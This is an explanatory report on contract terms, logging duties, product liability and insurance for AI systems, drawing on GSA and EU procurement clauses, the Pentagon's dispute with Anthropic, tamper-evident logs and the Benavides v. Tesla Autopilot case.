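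One month is too short for a fair test. If stops are independent, a shuttle with a true dry rate of 3 per 1,000 km, 50 percent above the limit, would have about a 29 percent chance of making 4 or fewer stops in 2,000 km and so staying within the limit. Over 20,000 km, that chance would fall below 1 percent. The contract could use the monthly figure to trigger an investigation and the annual figure to decide whether the operator may end the lease.

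### What public buyers require

The newest large-scale example of such terms is a clause for large language models from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many US federal agencies. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, a departure from GSA's own regulations that officials can use before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley (2026), it applies when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data. It would not cover the shuttle's driving model, but it could cover an assistant that summarises patients' records for a federal hospital.

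*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes several terms that matter for safety. The contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safeguards or performance. The government may run its own tests of the model, including for safety and truthfulness, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The Wiley alert adds that the clause overrides the supplier's conflicting terms of service, and that the contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

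Seven days is a long time to wait for notice of a model change when the equipment can hurt people. Ten shuttles that each drive 100 km a day would cover 7,000 km with the altered model before the supplier had to tell the operator. The supplier is also the first to judge whether a change is material. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points to a more useful feature of the clause, the pairing of notice with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. An operator can do little with a notice if it cannot try the new version first.

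An operator's unrestricted right to suspend the software suits an AI office assistant, since staff can go back to working without it. A hospital cannot suspend the software in its ventilators until it has a replacement. The supplier's right to suspend should concern the hospital even more, because software suppliers commonly reserve the right to cut off customers who pay late or break the terms of use. A safety-critical contract should require the supplier to give enough notice for the operator to change systems safely.

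GSA's clause is subject to instructions that cover the whole US government. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 that their AI contracts must include terms on testing, monitoring and the use of government data. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it, and stop using it if it did not comply. These instructions bind agencies rather than suppliers, so an agency still needs a contract term to obtain the supplier's logs.

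European public buyers can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI*, last updated in February 2025. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position. According to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, they largely follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include risk management, training data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. A second template covers AI that is not high-risk, according to Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*.

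A public buyer can use the model clauses to make these duties binding on its supplier, whatever date the Act sets for them. The buyer has to attach the clauses to a complete contract, because they do not cover liability or payment. It also has to set numerical requirements, because a duty to achieve "appropriate" accuracy would not have decided the dispute over the nine stops.

Sanchez-Graells, in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, criticised the earlier 2023 version of the model clauses because clauses copied from the AI Act carry the Act's shortcomings into public contracts. This is a real danger for a buyer who attaches the template without adding to it. The objection is weaker when the buyer uses the template as a checklist and then adds an operational domain, thresholds and remedies.

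### Indemnities and liability caps

Suppose a defect in the shuttle injures a passenger and the bus company has to pay €3 million. Under the indemnity alone, the supplier would reimburse the full amount. With the liability cap of one year's fee, the supplier pays €240,000 and the bus company bears €2.76 million. A guide in the National Law Review describes a compromise called a supercap, which applies only to certain kinds of harm and is set at a multiple of the general cap. A supercap of five times the annual fee would raise the supplier's share to €1.2 million.

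Suppliers have a fair argument for some cap on their liability. A company that earns €240,000 a year from a contract cannot accept unlimited liability at that price, because one accident could bankrupt it and leave every other customer without support. But a cap based on the fee is unrelated to the harm the equipment can do, since a cheap sensor can cause as serious a crash as an expensive one.

Caps like this are nearly universal in ordinary business software contracts. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) draws on 16,140 agreements signed with the company's templates, including contracts for online software (SaaS). In the year to June 2026, 99 percent of the software contracts set a cap as a multiple of fees, and 96 percent set that multiple at one. Only 6.9 percent had a higher cap for particular claims. Unlimited liability for some claims appeared in 10.2 percent,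 up from 1.1 percent a year earlier, but mostly for extreme conduct such as fraud or gross negligence. Only 26 percent promised a measured level of service.

Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data from the contract-rating company TermScout to compare AI contracts with the wider software market. The figures are percentages of contracts.

| Term | AI vendors | SaaS in general |
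|---|---|---|
| The vendor caps its own liability | 88 | 81 |
| The contract caps the customer's liability | 38 | 44 |
| The vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17 | 42 |
| The vendor promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17 | 36 |
| The vendor may use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92 | 63 |

Mack does not give the number of AI contracts in the sample, and neither dataset focuses on aviation, transport or medicine, where buyers may negotiate harder. The largest differences are still informative. AI vendors cap their liability about as often as other software vendors, but they are much less likely to promise that the product works as described. The missing warranty may hurt the customer more than the cap, because without a warranty the customer may have no breach to claim for.

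Some vendors go further and make customers responsible for whatever the AI produces. Common Paper found new clauses like this in 2026, some justified on the grounds that the customer controls how the AI behaves. The commentary on a sample addendum for AI contracts in Business Law Today (2024) takes the opposite view, that the customer usually controls only its own use of the system and the data it puts in. Either view can be right, depending on the product. The bus company chooses the shuttle's route and hours but cannot change the driving model, so it seems right for the company to answer for the route and hours and the developer for the model.

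Buyers may be finding it harder to negotiate such terms. Loeb's *AI Contracting* (2026), a law firm's account of a conference it held, reports that vendors now resist protections that used to be routine, such as unlimited liability for breaches of confidentiality. It adds that many vendors cannot answer basic questions about their own products, and that this is often more worrying than the contract terms. An indemnity is also worth only as much as the supplier can pay, and Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* reports that some insurers are starting to limit or exclude coverage for losses caused by AI.

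### Duties passed down to model suppliers

The shuttle's developer may license its camera model from a supplier that has no contract with the bus company. The developer therefore has to get the same commitments from the supplier that it has made to the bus company. If it must give the bus company 30 days' notice of changes but the supplier gives it only seven, it will break its promise the first time the supplier changes the model. Liability caps can cause a similar problem. If the developer pays the bus company €240,000 for a fault in the camera model, but the supplier has capped its liability at €30,000, the developer loses €210,000 for a fault it did not cause.

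Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that GSA's June draft imposed duties on developers, operators, integrators and service providers who might have no part in the main contract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model. Will reports that Nvidia argued obligations should depend on who handles the data rather than who developed the model. After these objections, GSA narrowed the final clause to pass duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

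This boundary is sensible for protecting data but poor for safety. A company that trained a model and never sees the customer's data cannot leak that data, but any defect in the model remains wherever the customer runs it. If nobody can obtain a warranty from the model's developer, the company that builds the model into a product has to test it thoroughly and accept the risk, or choose another model.

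Article 25 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The article does not provide for compensation, and it does not apply directly to road vehicles.

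Suppliers of general-purpose models have tended to restrict dangerous uses instead of giving warranties for them. Meta's 2024 policy for its Llama 3.1 models prohibited using them to operate critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including medicine, critical infrastructure and the safety components of products.

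These restrictions resemble an operational domain, and they are reasonable when the supplier has not tested the model for such work. But a prohibition mainly protects the supplier. If a developer broke Meta's policy by using Llama to steer the shuttle, Meta could end the developer's licence and deny responsibility, but the passengers would be no safer. Even if a hospital follows OpenAI's policy and has a doctor check every result, OpenAI does not promise how many results will be wrong.

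### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented dispute over AI contract terms concerns a restriction of this kind. Anthropic prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" wording in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept a similar term. Anthropic refused the day before the deadline.

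On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk instead of simply buying from another supplier, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts the lost business at billions of dollars. The company said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The department feared that a model with too many restrictions might stop working during a military operation.

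The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a broader law. The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter, because the law covers anyone who can manipulate a product to deny its function. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse argued that the court would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels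 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Neither case depended on whether someone had broken a contract. The government used a security law to punish a supplier for refusing a contract term, which an ordinary buyer could not do. If a developer refused to let a bus company run its shuttles in heavy rain, for example, the company could only look for another supplier.

The appeals court identified a problem that ordinary operators share. Anthropic said it had no way to turn Claude off remotely, but the court replied that the company shapes the model's behaviour in each new version, and that the department could not use systems "trapped in amber". Advance notice, a test version and the right to keep the old model reduce an operator's dependence on its supplier, but only until the old version stops receiving security updates or no longer works with newer equipment.

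### Whether large buyers can set terms for everyone

A contract binds only the parties who sign it. A pedestrian injured by the shuttle normally cannot sue for breach of the warranty on emergency stops and has to rely on the general law of liability. The parties can also agree to relax the contract's terms. The bus company could overlook the nine stops in return for a lower fee, without passengers knowing.

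Secrecy makes this worse. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) found that AI-specific terms are rare in a set of more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023. Most commercial contracts never become public, and companies often settle disputes privately. If the bus company and the developer settle a dispute on confidential terms, the next town to lease the shuttle may not learn that the vehicle made 25 emergency stops per 1,000 km in heavy rain. Every operator should insist on the right to share safety data with regulators and other operators, even if it agrees to keep the price secret.

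Small buyers also have little bargaining power. A single clinic that objects to a large model supplier's standard terms must usually accept them or go without. The usual reply is that large buyers can bargain for everyone, because once a supplier has built the logs, test versions and notice procedures that a national government requires, offering them to other customers costs little. There are signs of this. IAPP reports that private companies are beginning to treat the EU's public-sector clauses as a source of good practice. Zava recommends copying the structure of GSA's clause into private contracts, but without assuming that a private buyer has GSA's bargaining power.

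GSA's experience shows how far that power extends. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft already contained concessions to industry, including trade secret protection and a chance for suppliers to correct a breach before GSA terminated the contract for cause. The final clause limits a supplier's liability for decommissioning costs after such a termination to 25 percent of the affected order. But GSA kept the requirement that suppliers report harmful changes and strengthened its right to suspend, which in the June draft lasted only until the supplier fixed the problem.

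The reply is therefore right about information and control, which cost suppliers little, and less convincing about money. It also assumes that the large buyer wants safer terms, whereas the Pentagon used its power to demand fewer restrictions. Towns and hospitals could achieve more by buying together. Fifty towns that leased shuttles under one contract could require a common definition of an emergency stop and pool their logs. If each town's shuttles drove 2,000 km a month, the group would collect 100,000 km of evidence in one month, which would take a single town more than four years.

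## Records, liability and insurance

To get compensation, a pedestrian injured by a driverless shuttle has to persuade a court that the bus company or the developer is legally responsible. Most of the evidence is in the shuttle's computer or on the developer's servers, so the case may depend on what the system recorded and who controls the record.

### What a record has to contain

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 10 m/s on a wet street and a pedestrian is standing in its path. The monitor hands control to the brakes when the pedestrian is 17.6 m away, but the shuttle still hits the pedestrian at about 7 m/s. A useful record would contain at least this:

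| Item | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Lidar distance 17.6 m, speed 10 m/s, camera images | What the system could have detected |
| Versions | Fingerprints of the driving model and the monitor's settings | Whether the approved software was running |
| Monitor state | Margin 0.1 m, assumed braking 4 m/s² | Whether the monitor acted when its rule required |
| Decision | Backup took over and ordered full braking | Which component controlled the shuttle |
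| Human action | Remote operator opened the alarm after 6 seconds | Whether a person could have intervened |
| Outcome | Measured braking 2 m/s² | Whether the machine did what the software expected |

These entries suggest that the monitor's assumption about the brakes led to the crash. Without the last row, the crash could look like a failure of the camera model. The record narrows the dispute to whether the developer should pay for assuming a dry road or the bus company should pay for running the shuttle in the rain.

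Records of software agents also need to show where each agent got its authority. A clinician may instruct a planning agent, which instructs a second agent that uses an email tool. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that existing authorisation systems typically keep only the most recent caller in such a chain. A hospital investigating a misdirected referral would then learn which program sent it, but not who authorised the task.

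### How a log exposes tampering

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single digit of the data produces a completely different hash. In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

$$H_i = \text{SHA-256}(H_{i-1} \,\Vert\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record, $H_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone edits last Tuesday's braking record, every later fingerprint stops matching.

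However, the developer could recalculate the whole chain after the edit. A digital signature stops outsiders from doing this, because signing requires a secret key, but the developer probably holds that key. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to an outside witness, such as the bus company's insurer, every midnight, it cannot rewrite the previous day's log without creating a mismatch. The developer could still leave out an event before midnight.

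*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that gives the user a signed receipt for each decision. The prototype also groups records into a Merkle tree, which combines their hashes in pairs until one remains. To check that a log of 100,000 records contains a particular one, an auditor needs about 17 hashes instead of the entire log. Anyone who kept a receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record.

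None of this makes a record true. If the lidar reported the wrong distance, the log preserves that error. Beshane also leaves out of scope an attacker who controls the code, keys and logs together, and one who restores an older copy of the whole log. A signature proves that someone with the key signed a statement, but not that the model ran as described.

Storing hashes instead of raw data protects privacy only partly. There are eight common blood types, so anyone can calculate all eight hashes and find the one that matches a patient's stored hash. A hash of a camera image is also useless to a court if nobody kept the image.

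### The cost of a record that survives a crash

Computers usually hold new data in temporary memory before writing it to permanent storage. If a collision cuts the power in between, the last records disappear, and these are the ones investigators need most. Beshane measured the cost of waiting for permanent storage on a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip, using four parallel workers:

| Method | Median delay | Decisions per second |
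|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| Signed record, not yet in permanent storage | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed record in permanent storage | 16 ms | About 242 |

Much of the 16 ms was queueing, because all the workers had to write to one ordered log. With a single worker the delay was about 4 ms.

Either delay would be acceptable for a shuttle that makes ten decisions a second, since it travels only 16 cm in 16 ms. Its brakes should still never wait for a log entry, and the backup can brake while the computer writes it. A hospital agent can wait, so its enforcement layer could hold a prescription until the record is safely stored. Beshane tested one simple rule on one machine, and the delay would differ on a vehicle's hardware.

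### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies individual entries, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. The manufacturer of a medical device has to decide whether "events" include the monitor's state or a doctor's decision to override it.

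Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026 for listed uses, such as safety components of electricity grids, and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

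These duties do not apply directly to road vehicles, which have their own recorders. In the European Union, every new car and van has needed an event data recorder since July 2024. It saves data such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. US law does not require a recorder, but most new cars have one, and it must meet federal standards. In December 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the sampling rate from two to ten times a second. The first compliance date is in September 2027.

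These devices were designed for cars with human drivers. They can show that the shuttle braked late, but not that its camera model missed a pedestrian. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires a second recorder that stores when the automated system was on, when it signalled the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These records help establish whether the person or the system was driving, but not what the system perceived.

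An injured person may also struggle to get the data. In the United States, data in an event recorder belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order. EU vehicle rules make anonymised data available to authorities for accident research, so access for a lawsuit depends on national law. The most detailed records are usually in the manufacturer's systems, and neither the US nor the EU recorder rules give claimants access to them.

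### The new EU Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 gives injured people in the European Union a way to obtain such records. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. A shuttle sold in November 2026 therefore stays under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2030, unless it is later modified so substantially that it legally counts as a new product.

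Under the directive, a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Compensation covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and loss of data that the claimant did not use for work. Companies cannot claim, and manufacturers cannot exclude their liability to injured people by contract.

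Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The developer of the shuttle's camera model can be liable alongside the company that built the model into the vehicle. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for that product.

The directive also extends responsibility beyond the date of sale. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It can no longer use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. If an overnight update makes the shuttle's monitor less sensitive, the developer is responsible for the result. If the bus company substantially modifies the software without the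 developer's involvement, it can become liable as a manufacturer.

A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters for the shuttle because an injured pedestrian could do little with unlabelled sensor data.

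The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The directive's explanatory recitals give missing logging equipment as an example of a breached requirement. Article 12 of the AI Act could therefore affect compensation claims as well as regulators' inspections. A manufacturer whose medical device lacks the required logs might have to prove the device's safety without the best evidence.

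If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind it typically causes, the court also presumes causation. A broader rule applies to technically complex cases. A claimant who still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure has to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court then presumes them. The manufacturer can rebut every presumption. How much the broader rule helps claimants will depend on how national judges interpret "excessive difficulties" and "likely".

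Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts can only interpret existing national law as consistently with the directive as possible.

The directive does not cover a bus company that operates the shuttle carelessly. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made such negligence claims easier through disclosure and a presumption of causation. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it expected no agreement. Claims against operators therefore still fall under national law, which differs considerably between countries.

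### Negligence, defects and federal approval in the United States

American claimants can usually sue for negligence or product liability. In a negligence claim, they argue that someone failed to take reasonable care, for instance that a bus company ignored repeated alarms. In a product liability claim, they argue that the product had a manufacturing defect, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. State law governs most of these claims, and courts have not settled whether software on its own is a product.

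The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes Florida's two tests for defective design. One is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in reasonably foreseeable use. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the danger, so that omitting it made the product unsafe. For the shuttle, a speed limit of 7.4 m/s on wet roads would be a strong candidate for such an alternative.

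Federal approval can prevent a court from reaching these questions. In 1996 a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond its rated pressure during an operation on Charles Riegel, and it burst. Riegel and his wife sued, but in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that federal law barred their claims. The catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding form of review, and Congress had prohibited states from imposing requirements on such devices beyond the federal ones. A jury's finding that the approved design was unsafe would have amounted to such a requirement.

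Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements, for instance by departing from the approved design. Manufacturers also get much less protection from lawsuits over devices that reach the market because they resemble an existing device, under the court's earlier decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). The court noted in *Riegel* that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 hours on this lighter review. Most AI devices have taken the lighter route, so their manufacturers can usually be sued.

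The argument for *Riegel* is that a jury sees only the injured patient, while the FDA also considers the patients whom a device helps. This is persuasive for a catheter, whose design stays the same, but weaker for a model whose performance can decline as patients and equipment change. If the FDA approved the model without requiring drift monitoring, a claim that the manufacturer should have monitored it anyway would probably fail because it would add to the FDA's requirements.

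Carmakers have no comparable protection, because no federal authority approves cars before sale and the federal vehicle safety statute preserves claims under state law. Claims can still fail if they conflict with a deliberate federal policy. In aviation, a federal appeals court held in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016) that the FAA's approval of an engine did not by itself bar claims that its design was defective.

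### The crash in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, using the driver-assistance system Autopilot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the largely undisputed facts. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

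The Tesla drove past a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning of them and did not apply its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot aborted and displayed a visual alert.

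McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching. A car travelling at 62 miles per hour covers that distance in 11 seconds. He also accepted that he was responsible for driving safely even with Autopilot on.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo argued that Tesla had made such inattention too easy. The owner's manual limited Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere. Over three months, the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. McGee often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. Tesla's records showed this misuse, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

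According to the Chamber of Commerce's brief, the plaintiffs proposed three safeguards that the car lacked: software limits on where Autopilot worked, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Tesla replied that no car in 2019 had all three, and that the driver was solely to blame. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this defence had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. Benavides Leon and Angulo, however, were bystanders who had made no decision about Autopilot.

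### The missing crash data

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" with camera images and other data, received an acknowledgement and marked its own copy for deletion. The plaintiffs began requesting crash data in May 2023. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes how Tesla repeatedly said it could not find the snapshot, although it had been on the company's servers all along.

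The police had not obtained the data either. A Florida investigator testified that a Tesla lawyer told him what to write in his request for data, according to trial transcripts cited in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025). In June 2019 he took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician later swore he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.

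The plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police in 2024 and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that he opened a forensic copy and found the data within minutes, along with an acknowledgement that Tesla had received the snapshot. The acknowledgement left on the car worked much like the receipts in Beshane's prototype, because it showed that a record existed on a server the plaintiffs could not search.

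Electrek calls Tesla's conduct a cover-up, and an engineer on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to punish Tesla by deciding the case in their favour, or at least to treat it as proven that Autopilot was defective. Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, and instead ordered it to pay the cost of recovering them.

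Under the new EU directive, a court can presume a defect when a defendant fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce, without finding that the failure was deliberate. That seems the better rule for machine records, because an outsider can rarely prove why a file went missing. It might not have changed this case, since the plaintiffs had the data before trial.

The case also shows how short the AI Act's six-month minimum is. Under such a rule, Tesla could have deleted the snapshot by the end of October 2019, but the family did not sue until April 2021. The EU directive gives claimants three years to sue from when they know of the damage, the defect and the liable party, normally with a limit of ten years after the product went on the market. Records of serious events should be kept for at least as long as people have the right to sue over them.

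Physical evidence can disappear even sooner. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to ask their insurer to hold a written-off car until they know what happened. The Benavides plaintiffs were lucky that the police had kept the computers. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

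### The verdict and the appeal

The recovered video showed the Tesla identifying a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Braking at 8 m/s², it would have needed about 157 feet to stop, so even braking immediately at the first detection would barely have been enough. The plaintiffs also claimed that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, which would have left ample room. Tesla used the same video to argue that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

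In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee, who had already settled, responsible for the rest. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement.

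Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, partly because of the dispute over the data. During the trial, Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla says this led the jury to punish it for a cover-up that Bloom had not found. In February 2026 Bloom rejected the request, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

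Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber argues that the verdict penalises Tesla for offering some safety technology without offering more, and that braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused false stops. Tests of runtime monitors show that false stops are a real problem, but the objection about false stops does not apply to restricting Autopilot to suitable roads.

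The punitive damages look more vulnerable. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to let another plaintiff seek them over similar Autopilot features, because the features were state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case before trial, partly because the Benavides plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punishment.

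Even if the court allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want them limited to three times the compensation if the verdict survives, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, or $387 million if based on the full amount of roughly $129 million, in which case the punitive award could stand.

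Blame would also be divided differently in Europe. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink when someone else contributed to the harm. If a court valued the damage at the same $129 million, Tesla would owe all of it and could then try to recover part from McGee. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Ordinary liability policies often do not mention AI. A policy that covers a clinic's negligence may therefore cover a mistake involving AI software, even if the insurer did not consider that risk when it set the price. Insurers have begun adding exclusions for AI.

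Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. One of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms "arising out of 'generative artificial intelligence'". The definition of that term covers trained models that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. A tool that summarises patient records clearly meets this definition. The shuttle's driving model produces steering commands, which an insurer could argue are "responses".

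The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. It removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own. An operator whose policy has such an exclusion could have to pay all the compensation for an AI-related claim itself.

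Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It can cover losses that result when a model performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent. Munich Re has insured AI developers' performance guarantees since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines a safety standard and independent tests with insurance.

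An insurance policy that covers a fall in a model's accuracy requires monitoring, because the policyholder needs measurements to prove the fall. A hospital that learns patient outcomes late may be unable to show that its model deteriorated while the policy was in force.

### Whether insurers will enforce monitoring

Kvist, Dattani and Wang, the founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argue in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) that insurers can make AI safer before regulators do. They point to fire insurers, which helped create building standards, and car insurers, which paid for crash tests. An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has a reason to demand precautions and check that they work.

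Discounts alone may be too small to have this effect. If the shuttle has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a €3 million injury, the expected loss is €3,000 a year. A monitor that halves the risk would save the insurer €1,500 a year, and a discount of that size would not persuade the bus company to spend €10,000 a year on monitoring. The insurer would have more influence if it refused to cover a shuttle without a monitor, provided the company could not buy cover elsewhere or run the service uninsured.

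The insurer also has to know the risk. Under a traditional actuarial rule, it needs about 1,082 claims to estimate their frequency within 5 percent, with 90 percent confidence. If shuttles caused one injury claim per 200,000 km, the group of 50 towns, driving a combined 100,000 km a month, would need about 180 years to produce that many claims. In 2024, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two injury claims where human drivers would have had about 26. This is good evidence that the cars were safer, but with only two claims, the true rate could be more than three times the observed one. Two claims are also far too few to price the effect of one monitor against another.

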